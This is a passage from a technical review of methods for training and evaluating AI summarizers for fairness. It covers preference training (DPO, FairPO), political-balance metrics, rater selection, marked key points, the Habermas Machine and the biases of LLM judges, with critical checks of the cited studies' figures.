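- x is the source, y₁ the preferred summary and y₂ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to summary y.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, which has usually learned by imitation.
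- β controls how strongly the method holds the model to that starting point. A smaller β lets it move further.
- σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all preference pairs.

The formula comes from two assumptions. The first is that each summary has a hidden score r, and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The second is that training should maximize the score minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The best possible model then gives each summary a probability of π₀(y|x) × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives

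r = β log [π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for both summaries of one source, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as more stable and much simpler to implement than reinforcement learning.

For one of the agency's notes about a woman in pain, the preferred summary is "The patient has pain and lives alone" and the rejected one is "The patient lives alone". Suppose the model can write only these two summaries and has learned the editors' rates, so it gives the preferred summary a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.6. Before training, both ratios in the formula are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is 0.693.

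Now suppose training raises the probability of mentioning pain to 0.8. The first ratio becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and the second becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the difference between the logarithms is log 6, σ gives 6/7, and the loss falls to 0.154. The table compares this loss with the imitation loss for the same notes:

| Model's probability of mentioning pain | Imitation loss | DPO loss |
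|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.754 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 1.424 | 0.071 |
| 99% | 2.767 | 0.007 |

Imitation penalises the model for mentioning pain more often than the editors did, whereas DPO keeps rewarding more frequent mentions until the model mentions pain 100 per cent of the time. Each training step makes the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

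The model can only learn from differences between the two summaries in a pair. Two summaries sampled from the agency's model will differ over pain 48 per cent of the time, which is often enough for training. But if the editors had never mentioned some important fact, the model would almost never mention it either, so comparing its own summaries would not help, and someone would have to write the better summary.

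### Two extra losses for political news

Two methods for political news contrast left- and right-leaning articles instead of using preference pairs. Both use the AllSides roundups that Lee and colleagues collected, each paired with its three source articles. Both still train the model to imitate the roundup, but add a term to the loss.

Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, train the model to write the right-leaning article from the left-leaning one, and the reverse:

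total loss = imitation loss + λ × (loss for writing each side's article from the other's)

The weight λ sets how much the second part matters. This loss only pulls the two sides together. A model that has read only the left-leaning article can best predict the parts of the right-leaning one that both share, so the training is meant to teach it to focus on common ground. The most effective version was trained on the pairs of articles with the most words that appeared in only one of the two.

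The table gives the slant score from the NeuS study, based on emotive words that the roundup does not contain, and the BLEU score against the roundup:

| Training | Slant (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| NeuS-Title, without the extra loss | 2.53 | 12.05 |
| Extra loss in both directions | 1.78 | 9.31 |
| Extra loss, left to right only | 2.33 | not given |
| Extra loss, right to left only | 2.47 | not given |

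Training in both directions cut slant by 30 per cent. Bang and colleagues argue that one-way training had weaker results because it teaches the model the opposite slant instead of neutrality. When the extra loss was weighted too heavily, at λ = 1.5, slant rose in most versions, which is unsurprising when the texts the model is trained to write are themselves partisan. People judged the two-way model's output less biased than NeuS-Title's 53 per cent of the time and equally biased 23 per cent of the time.

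One printed example shows that the slant score can't detect when a calmly worded headline favours one side in its selection of facts. The left-leaning headline was about officers firing tear gas at peaceful protesters to clear the way for Donald Trump's photo opportunity, and the right-leaning one was about Trump honouring a church burned in riots. The best model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests". Bang and colleagues count this as a success because "protests" replaced "riots". But the model's headline keeps the burned church and drops the tear gas, while the AllSides headline mentioned the dispersal of the protesters.

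*Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* presents a model called NeutraSum, which adds two losses. Both use cosine similarity, written "sim", which measures how closely two of the model's internal representations point in the same direction. Here s represents the three source articles, from which the model writes its summary, Y represents the roundup, and L and R represent partisan articles from another collection:

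- equal-distance loss = |sim(s, L) − sim(s, R)|
- contrastive loss = −log [e^(sim(s, Y)/τ) ÷ (e^(sim(s, Y)/τ) + e^(sim(s, L)/τ) + e^(sim(s, R)/τ))]

The equal-distance loss keeps s as similar to the left as to the right. That alone is a weak requirement, because a text about gardening might be equally unlike both. The contrastive loss adds a direction, pulling s towards the roundup and pushing it away from both sets of partisan articles. (The temperature τ sets how sharply it distinguishes between them.)

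The model is thus trained toward the editor's text in two ways. It learns to imitate the words, and the additional loss moves its output closer to the text. The paper calls the editor's text a "bias-free target", but if the AllSides editors share a bias, the additional loss will strengthen that bias in the model.

NeutraSum's gains are small. Its score for emotional intensity was 1.72, compared with 1.81 for NeuS-Title and 1.48 for the roundups. Its ROUGE-1 recall was much higher than NeuS-Title's, at 52.9 against 35.1 per cent, but the two new losses can't be the reason, because recall was 53.0 per cent when they had almost no weight. The paper presents a NeutraSum summary about the Texas abortion ban as an example of neutral reporting of both sides, but it includes the claim that "opponents say it does not go far enough", which is close to the reverse of what opponents of a ban argue.

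### Preference pairs for reviews and tweets

FairPO, the method in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, does without the editor. It needs no reference summaries, only documents with group labels, such as positive and negative reviews. It builds each preference pair in four steps:

1. The model summarizes the full set of documents.
2. The Equal Coverage measure, which compares how well each group's documents support the summary, identifies the most overrepresented and the most underrepresented group.
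3. The model writes two more summaries, one after the removal of a few documents from the overrepresented group and one after the removal of a few from the underrepresented group. The share removed is 10 per cent, or about one review in a set of eight.
4. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred summary and the one with the worst becomes the rejected summary.

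If the first summary of eight reviews dwells on complaints, leaving out a negative review will probably make a new summary milder, and leaving out a positive one will probably make it harsher. This gives a more varied set of summaries to choose from than sampling the same prompt three times.

FairPO then weights the summaries so that training corrects slant across the whole collection. For each group, the weight of a preferred summary is

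w = 2 ÷ (1 + (O ÷ U)^(C/τ))

O measures how strongly recent summaries have overrepresented the group, and U how strongly they have underrepresented it. C is positive if the summary being weighted overrepresents the group and negative if it underrepresents it, and τ sets how quickly the weight changes. For example, if recent summaries have overrepresented negative reviews so that O ÷ U is 2, and τ is 1, a preferred summary with C = −1 gets a weight of 1.33 and one with C = 1 gets 0.67. For rejected summaries the fraction is inverted, so training most strongly discourages those that add to the slant. Each summary's final weight is the average of its weights across all groups.

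The tests used Amazon reviews in sets of 8, tweets labelled left, centre or right in sets of 20, and tweets for or against a subject in sets of 30. Each dataset had 1,000 sets for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, and the summaries were about 50 words long. The table gives the average Equal Coverage score, followed by Coverage Parity, which measures consistent slant. Lower is fairer for both. OPTune is a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in Equal Coverage:

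| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.14 / 1.30 | 5.12 / 1.57 | 5.11 / 1.35 |
| Fairness prompt | 4.80 / 0.79 | 4.68 / 0.88 | 4.78 / 0.65 |
| DPO | 4.72 / 0.94 | 4.39 / 1.03 | 4.46 / 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 / 0.69 | 4.17 / 0.65 | 4.35 / 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 / 0.50 | 4.04 / 0.43 | 4.15 / 0.46 |

FairPO cut the consistent slant by 62 to 73 per cent but the imbalance within individual summaries by only 12 to 21 per cent. The weights seem responsible for much of the reduction in consistent slant. In one of the three divisions of the data, removing them raised Llama's Coverage Parity from 0.39 to 0.64, and the other models' by similar amounts. A fifth method, which used reinforcement learning, barely improved Llama and was too unstable to train on the other two. On the for-or-against tweets, the fairness prompt did better than FairPO for Llama,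 bringing Coverage Parity down to 0.29, compared with 0.66.

To check quality, the researchers had another language model compare summaries from before and after training. FairPO's summaries won slightly more often than they lost on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy for all three models, so training for fairness did not appear to reduce quality.

The fairness scores aren't fully independent of the training, because the paper uses Equal Coverage both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. A model trained this way should improve on that measure even if readers notice no difference in fairness. The only independent check is a comparison of 30 pairs of Amazon summaries, in which raters found FairPO's fairer in 18 and ordinary DPO's fairer in 9. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but a simple two-sided sign test on those two counts gives p = 0.12.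 The comparison also didn't include the original models.

In one example, the model trained with DPO wrote that a tablet "receives generally positive reviews", and the model trained with FairPO wrote that it "receives mixed reviews". If most buyers liked the tablet, a shopper might find the first summary more useful.

### Asking for fairness in the prompt

Changing the instructions takes far less work than training. The fairness prompt in the table, which comes from Zhang and colleagues, is an instruction to follow the distribution of the groups in the source, and so in effect gives the model a definition of fairness. It improved the overall scores of all three models, though it slightly worsened Gemma's Equal Coverage on the left-right tweets, from 4.20 to 4.33.

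Prompting reduced quality much more. On relevance, the prompted summaries lost more comparisons than they won, by 6 percentage points for Mistral, 19 for Llama and 51 for Gemma. Telling a model about the distribution also requires the user to know it.

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried to avoid that requirement by prompting the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They borrowed the idea from psychology research, which has found that people often reason better about "8 out of 10" than about an abstract probability.

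They tested 900 sets of Amazon reviews and 900 sets of political tweets. In a third of the sets the two sides were equal, and in the rest one side had 75 per cent. The table gives the percentage of unfair review summaries (BUR) with four prompts:

| Model | Plain request | "Be fair" added | Counting | Counting, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.6 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.7 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 51.4 |
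| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 59.3 | 62.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 55.6 |

Telling a model to be fair had almost no effect, except that it made the smallest Llama less fair. The counting prompt alone made four of the five models less fair. Combined with "Let's think step by step", it helped, but over half the summaries were still unfair. In a printed example, the smaller Llama did not count the reviews as instructed and just wrote that the product had mixed reviews, while the larger one began by reporting four positive and four negative reviews. All five models are now old, and current ones may follow such instructions better.

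On the political tweets, BUR stayed within about two points of 66.7 per cent whatever the prompt. This is suspicious because exactly two thirds of the sets were lopsided. Summaries that always gave the two parties equal space would pass on all the balanced sets and fail on all the others. The average shortfall (UER) also fits this explanation. An even summary of a 75-to-25 source has a shortfall of 12.5 points, which averages 8.3 over all 900 sets, and Huang and colleagues report about 8.7 for the plain request. The models may therefore have treated the parties equally and failed a proportional test. Alternatively, BARTScore, which estimated each side's share, may be unable to tell the parties apart.

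### Who decides which summary is fairer

The main objection to preference training is that the bias can move from the editor to the rater. The DPO formula shows how this would happen. If raters choose the summary that mentions pain in a share p of comparisons, the loss is lowest when

new odds = old odds × [p ÷ (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Odds are the probability of mentioning pain divided by the probability of leaving it out. The agency's model starts with odds of 1.5 for men and 0.67 for women. With β at 1, three groups of raters would produce these results:

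| Raters choose the summary with pain (men / women) | Model mentions pain: men | Model mentions pain: women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 93% | 86% | 7 points |
| 90% / 70% | 93% | 61% | 32 points |
| 60% / 40% | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

Even raters who treat men and women alike leave a gap of 7 points, because training starts from a model that learned the editors' bias. Training on the second group's choices improves the summaries of both men and women but widens the gap from 20 points to 32. The third group has exactly the same habits as the editors, and training on its choices almost doubles the gap. A smaller β would widen the gap further.

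The raters for Stiennon and colleagues were not representative of the public. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine were in their twenties, ten in their thirties or forties, two in their fifties, and none was 60 or older. Thirteen were women, eight were men, and nobody chose "nonbinary / other". The absence of anyone 60 or older supports the prediction in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* that such a pool will neglect what matters to older people. The paper makes the same prediction about nonbinary people. It also describes the raters as mostly in their twenties, but fewer than half of the survey respondents were.

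Stiennon and colleagues recommended including affected groups among the raters when people might disagree about what a model should do, but they thought judging summaries was fairly straightforward. *Methodological reflections* rejects this exception for summarization, because summarizers may come to strongly influence how people see the world.

Hiring a wider range of raters might not change much. The OpenAI team defined its goal as summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments". It trained raters to agree with the researchers, kept those who did so often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers. This process could have excluded an older rater who consistently valued different details. The written instructions covered essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, but not the treatment of different groups.

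FairPO replaces the raters with a measure, which makes the choices consistent but not neutral. The earlier example of eight reviews included a summary that was perfect under Equal Coverage but unfair under BUR. FairPO would train a model to write that summary, while a version built on BUR would train the model to avoid it.

### Whether comparisons are easier to check

A defender of preference training can reply that bias is easier to find in a comparison than in a written summary. An auditor of an editor's summary has to work out what it includes, what it omits and whether the omissions matter. A comparison records one answer to one stated question, so the auditor can check it by asking someone else the same question.

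Tests of the reward model support this reply. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then found that the larger reward model preferred the improved versions 83 per cent of the time, about as often as a separate group of people did. But the model also had an unintended bias towards longer summaries. When the improvement made a summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people.

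The care agency could check its raters for sex bias in the same way. It would show them the same two summaries, sometimes with a man's note and sometimes with a woman's. If they chose the summary that mentions pain 90 per cent of the time for men and 70 per cent for women, 100 comparisons of each kind would be enough to rule out chance. Demir and colleagues found this kind of bias in their scoring model.

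However, giving raters a stated criterion has not made them agree much more. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons of general quality. Since guessing would give 50 per cent, that is about 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bang and colleagues, who asked which text was more biased, report 0.43 on a similar scale. Raters in the FairPO study had a list of opinions and a rule for counting them, but their agreement was still only 0.40. The tasks and formulas differ, so the order of these scores means little, but applying a written rule for fairness is clearly not mechanical.

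Discussion among raters can raise agreement without improving their judgements. The OpenAI researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* advises caution about that figure, because people in groups tend to conform. It recommends written criteria, practice with feedback and occasional comparisons with known answers. It also suggests asking raters to favour summaries in which each group's share is close to its share of the source.

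A record of comparisons also can't show what both summaries left out. If the agency draws two summaries at random from its imitation-trained model, then in 36 per cent of the pairs about women and 16 per cent of those about men, neither summary will mention pain. In those pairs, the rater will pick the clearer summary, and an auditor who repeats the comparison will probably agree.

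## Replacing one editor's summary as the standard

Comparing summaries with one another, or with an editor's, can't reveal an omission that they all share. Developers can use other standards, but each of them still depends on somebody's judgement:

| Standard | What the developer compares | What it can detect | Main cost | Whose judgement it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several references | The summary with several people's summaries | Choices peculiar to one editor | Several summaries for each source | The writers and whoever set their rules |
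| Marked key points | The summary with a list of points from the source | Omissions and false additions | Careful reading of every source | The people who mark the points |
| Political balance | Each side's share of the summary with a stated target | A consistent slant | Labels for the sources and a reliable classifier | Whoever defines the sides and the target |
| Readers' ratings | The summary with the source, or with another summary | Faults that readers notice | Pay and training | The readers and whoever wrote the questions |
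| Approval across groups | Opposed groups' ratings of the same text | A text that one side rejects | Recruiting people from every side | The participants and whoever chose the voting rule |
| AI judge | The summary with the source, or with another summary | Whatever the prompt asks about | Computing time and checks on the judge | The judge's developers and the prompt's author |

### Several writers and written rules

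The simplest change is to ask more people. Suppose five of the care agency's editors summarize each note independently, and each of them mentions pain for 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The developer then needs a rule for turning five summaries into one standard:

| Rule for including pain in the standard | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A single editor mentions it | 60% | 40% |
| At least three of five editors mention it | 68% | 32% |
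| At least one of five editors mentions it | 99% | 92% |

A majority vote widens the gap because all the editors have the same habit. Accepting anything at least one editor mentions nearly closes the gap, but it also lets in every minor detail that any of the five included, and no short summary could cover them all.

Recruiting a variety of writers helps if their habits differ. If two of the five editors always mention pain, a majority vote includes it for 94 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women. But developers can recruit for age, sex or politics much more easily than for habits that nobody has measured. The scoring method also has to reflect the differences between writers. When Shandilya and colleagues used a mix of left- and right-leaning references, average ROUGE scores still barely differed between a one-sided summary and a balanced one.

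A written rule, such as the earlier one that every reference must mention pain, addresses a known habit and needs only one editor per note. But someone has to foresee an omission to write a rule against it, and a general instruction to be fair leaves the editor to decide what is fair.

Professional editors can tone down their sources. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* used a language model to score emotive wording, and the source articles scored 3.78 and the expert-written summaries 2.34. Like the slant measure in the NeuS study, this score doesn't detect omissions.

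### Key points marked in the source

Instead of writing a model summary, people can mark in advance what any summary of a source should contain. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, used marked points to find out which automatic scores can be trusted. They studied summaries that are meant to present one political side's view of a topic, and built test summaries whose quality they knew:

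1. Five annotators highlighted the passages that supported the side's position in 50 documents.
2. A language model rewrote each passage as a short key point.
3. The researchers combined some of these points with wrong ones, which they took from the other side or made by reversing a correct point.

This produced 370 summaries, each with two known scores:

- coverage = correct points included ÷ all correct points in the source
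- faithfulness = correct points included ÷ all points included

One source made three key points against Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. It argued that he had shown authoritarian tendencies, that his plan for an election police force threatened democracy, and that his claim that Florida was the freest state contradicted his restrictions. A deliberately bad summary included the first and third points, but it also praised the police plan and added advice to Donald Trump from the other side's article. Its coverage is therefore 2 out of 3, and its faithfulness is 2 out of 4.

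Ri and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores matched the known coverage. They calculated a rank correlation over all the summaries, and also counted how often each score picked the better of two summaries of the same article:

| Score | Correlation with true coverage | Picked the better summary |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.71 | 73.9% |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 81.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 | 78.0% |
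| BLEURT | 0.09 | 53.0% |

They conclude that the traditional scores underperform and that language models are strong evaluators. The correlations support this, but the last column doesn't, because BERTScore and ROUGE-L picked the better summary more often than the judge did. The judge rated coverage from 1 to 5, so it may often have given two summaries the same mark. A developer comparing two summarizers on the same articles needs to know which summary of each article is better, and the traditional scores did at least as well at this.

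For faithfulness, the judge had the highest correlation, at 0.71, but it picked the better summary only 54 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. AlignScore, a model built to check factual consistency, had a correlation of 0.65 and picked the better summary 77 per cent of the time. ROUGE and BERTScore did worse than AlignScore on both measures. Ri and colleagues describe their work as scoring without references, so ROUGE presumably compared each summary with the source article. The results are therefore little evidence about ROUGE scores against an editor's summary.

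The scores also helped improve summaries. Having a model write nine summaries and keeping the one a judge scored highest worked better than elaborate prompts. Preference training on summaries ranked this way further improved the model's summaries, especially their faithfulness.

For the care agency, marked points would solve the problem that defeated the reference summaries. If a clinician marks pain as a key point in all 200 notes, the four summarizers score as follows:

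| Summarizer | Coverage of pain, men | Coverage of pain, women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions pain for everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions pain for no one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mentions pain for men only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mentions pain at random, at the editors' rates | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The correct summarizer now comes first. The agency still needs to report results for men and women separately, because the average doesn't distinguish the last two summarizers.

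The clinicians who mark the key points could have the same bias as the editors. A clinician who takes women's pain less seriously might mark it as a key point less often. The agency can guard against this by removing the patient's sex from a note, having the clinician mark that version, and using the same list of points for both the man and the woman. This works for matched notes but wouldn't help with political news, where people often disagree about which points are important.

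### A stated political balance

For news, researchers more often state a target for the balance between sides. *When Bigger Isn't Better*, published in April 2026, scored 13 open models on 181 news events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles. It used five measures:

- Equal Fairness labels each sentence of the summary as left, centre or right and takes the gap between the largest and smallest shares.
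- Ratio Fairness measures how far the political mix of the summary is from the mix of the articles.
- Neutralisation is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- Entity Coverage is the share of the people, organizations and places in the articles that the summary also names.
- Entity Sentiment Similarity compares the summary's tone towards the most frequently mentioned names with the articles' tone.

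The first two correspond to equal and proportional representation, which can rank the same summaries in opposite orders. Suppose that 60 per cent of the source material leans left, 20 per cent is centrist and 20 per cent leans right. Two ten-sentence summaries would compare like this:

| Left / centre / right sentences | Gap between largest and smallest share | Sentences to change to match the source |
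|---|---|---|
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 10 points | 2 |
| 6 / 2 / 2 | 40 points | 0 |

The 4/3/3 summary is much fairer by the equal standard, and the 6/2/2 summary is perfect by the proportional standard. We can't choose between the standards by calculation, because the choice depends on what readers are owed.

The models' scores show a similar reversal. Lower is fairer in both columns:

| Model | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness |
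|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.586 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 |

Of the 13 models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B had the two best scores for Equal Fairness and the two worst for Ratio Fairness. The models' published averages on the two measures have a rank correlation of about −0.68.

The difference between the two principles can't fully explain this. In 75 of the 181 events there were exactly three articles, one from each side, so equal and proportional shares were identical. A more likely cause is how the study measured the shares. For Equal Fairness, a classifier labelled individual sentences. For Ratio Fairness, it labelled the whole summary, and the researchers treated its confidence in each label as that side's share. But a classifier can give a right-leaning label 90 per cent confidence without 90 per cent of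 the summary's content leaning right. Which model looks fairest in these figures may therefore depend on how the classifier was used.

The study also tested four prompts that asked for fairness in different ways. Some improved the balance scores, depending on the model. But in all three model families, the summaries then named fewer of the people and organizations in the articles, so a summarizer can apparently become more balanced partly by being vaguer.

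This approach depends heavily on who labels the sources. Here the labels came from AllSides' ratings of publishers, so an even-handed article from a right-leaning outlet counted as right-leaning.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, avoided labelling the articles at all. They collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights in the United States. Four models summarized each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from each partisan set and calculated

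P = accuracy against the pro-Democratic set − accuracy against the pro-Republican set

If a classifier separates ordinary summaries from pro-Democratic ones 60 per cent of the time and from pro-Republican ones 65 per cent of the time, P is −5 points. Vijay and colleagues count this as a Democratic bias because the ordinary summaries are harder to distinguish from the pro-Democratic ones.

The average was −2.8 points. Model averages ranged from −4.9 for LLaMA-7B to almost zero for Vicuna-7B. The largest single figure was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns, while Vicuna's figure on that topic was slightly positive.

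These results show which partisan style the ordinary summaries resemble, but they don't establish that the summaries are slanted. The models wrote the partisan summaries used for comparison, so if their Republican summaries were caricatures, even a balanced summary would look more Democratic. Vijay and colleagues also did not measure the slant of the articles. If the articles leaned left, accurate summaries would too. The four models are several generations old, and three were small even for their time.

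### What readers think

People can also judge a summary directly against its source. For the *SEAHORSE* collection (2023), trained, full-time raters checked 96,645 summaries in six languages without comparing them with a reference. They first read each summary alone and answered questions about its clarity, repetition and grammar. They then saw the article and judged whether the summary contained only what the article supported, captured the main ideas and was concise.

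Raters judged the human-written references in the collection alongside the other summaries. They found 54 per cent of the references fully supported by the article, 68 per cent complete on the main ideas and 43 per cent concise, compared with 69, 71 and 56 per cent for summaries by a fine-tuned version of PaLM. The raters had practised on summaries with known answers, but two raters still agreed about the main ideas only 68 per cent of the time.

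None of the questions is about how a summary treats different groups, but the care agency could still use them by counting the answers for men and women separately. If raters found the main ideas in 90 per cent of summaries about men and 70 per cent of those about women, the agency would know to check what the women's summaries leave out. This works only if the raters themselves regard a woman's pain as a main idea.

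Readers and editors can disagree sharply about neutral wording. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which tells editors to avoid stating opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language. They used sentences that an editor had flagged as biased and rewritten. Although the task is rewriting rather than summarizing, it raises the same question of whether an editor's text should be the standard.

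GPT-4 rewrote 200 of the biased sentences under four sets of instructions. The researchers treated the words that the Wikipedia editor had removed as the right answer. GPT-4 removed 79 per cent of those words, but only 37 per cent of the words it removed were among them. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' 4, and added more words than it removed, while the editors mostly deleted words.

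Then 147 crowdworkers saw the biased original and both rewrites, without knowing who wrote which. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70 per cent of the time and more fluent about 61 per cent.

Some of the editors' changes are questionable. One editor changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "treats" them, which is a stronger claim. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". Each edit in the data is also a single editor's decision at one moment, and Wikipedia editors often disagree, so a model that differs from the editor has not necessarily made a mistake.

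Other examples count against the model. An editor removed "noted" from a description of a photographer. In one version GPT-4 removed it too, but added that the photographer was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". When asked only to detect bias, GPT-4 and two other models were right no more than 64 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50. They flagged as biased a sentence that accurately reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

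The crowdworkers' preference is also hard to interpret. The typical participant got two of the three training questions right, although the results were similar among those who got all three. GPT-4 also corrected grammar and style as well as removing bias, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people may find a smoother sentence more neutral. This could be tested by having a model correct only the grammar in the editors' versions and then repeating the comparison. Until then, the 70 per cent figure is evidence about which text sounds neutral to a general reader, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 applies the policy better than Wikipedia's editors do.

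### Approval from opposed groups

If neither editors nor general readers can be trusted to judge neutrality, a developer could ask whether people on both sides accept the same text. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

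1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best statements.
5. The participants vote on those statements and criticize the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

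In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's first statements with statements by a group member who had been trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

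To measure how much weight the statements gave minority views, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave its views a weight of 0.29. The statements revised after the criticisms gave them a weight of 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group. Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two thirds of the time.

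Approval still doesn't show that a summary is fair. The endorsement question measured whether participants personally agreed with the statement. In a bitter dispute, both sides might recognize their own arguments in a good summary without either agreeing with it. When 155 outside raters compared the statements, they rated the machine's as clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements fairly summarized the opinions or included the minority's view.

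Approval can also reward saying very little. In the earlier example of a tax debate, the left makes two points and the right makes two others. These invented figures show how many people on each side might approve of four summaries:

| Summary | Left | Right | Average, equal groups | Average, 80% left | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the left's points | 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% | 10% |
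| Both of the right's points | 10% | 90% | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| One point from each side | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "People disagree about the tax" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Unlike average ROUGE, approval ranks the even summary above both one-sided ones when the groups are the same size. But the empty summary scores higher still, so a developer would have to combine approval with a test of coverage. If 80 per cent of the participants are on the left and the developer takes a simple average, the left's own summary scores highest.

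The choice of voting rule therefore matters as much as the choice of participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it. It describes an earlier version of the machine that could use either the participants' average approval or only the approval of the most dissatisfied participant. The paper presents this adjustability as an advantage because the rule is explicit and anyone can see how it weighs a minority. The model that predicts people's rankings is harder to inspect. If it processes standard English better than other varieties, it will mispredict what some participants want before the voting rule is applied.

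The procedure needs real people with a stake in the issue, which makes it slow and expensive for routine summaries. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a claim that every participant wrongly believes can end up in the statement. Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it.

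### AI judges

A language model can cheaply apply any of these standards to thousands of summaries, but it has its own biases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian, and asked four LLM judges to choose the better of two summaries. The judges chose the longer summary in 74 per cent of the decided comparisons, and the winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than the losers. After the researchers made all the summaries almost equal in length, the longer one won 57 per cent.

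They then showed each judge the same two summaries in the opposite order. Between 24 and 53 per cent of the verdicts flipped to the other summary, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would flip 50 per cent. In most cases the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

The summaries were very similar, so many of these choices may have been close to arbitrary. Letting the judge declare a tie, and having it assess each criterion with some reflection before choosing, reduced the inconsistency by 44 to 65 per cent. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a judge that always preferred summaries that omitted women's pain would be perfectly consistent.

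AI judges may also undervalue human writing. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum articles with machine-written ones. The human summaries were all about 100 words long, and the models judged each pair in both orders. They rarely chose the human summary. Most favoured the machine summary more strongly the less wording the two shared, even when the machine summary came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

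The link with shared wording may be partly mechanical, because a judge comparing two nearly identical summaries tends to choose by position, which Fang and colleagues count as a tie. The judges could also be right to rank human summaries lower in some cases, since the CNN/DailyMail references have known faults and no person rated these pairs. But Liu and colleagues found that people usually preferred human summaries even to those of much stronger models. A developer who used judges like these to compare a summarizer with human writers might get the opposite result from one who asked people.

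Models used as judges may also favour their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to establish, because a model's own text may be better. Zarei and colleagues used one model as both a writer and a judge and found no overall preference for its own summaries.

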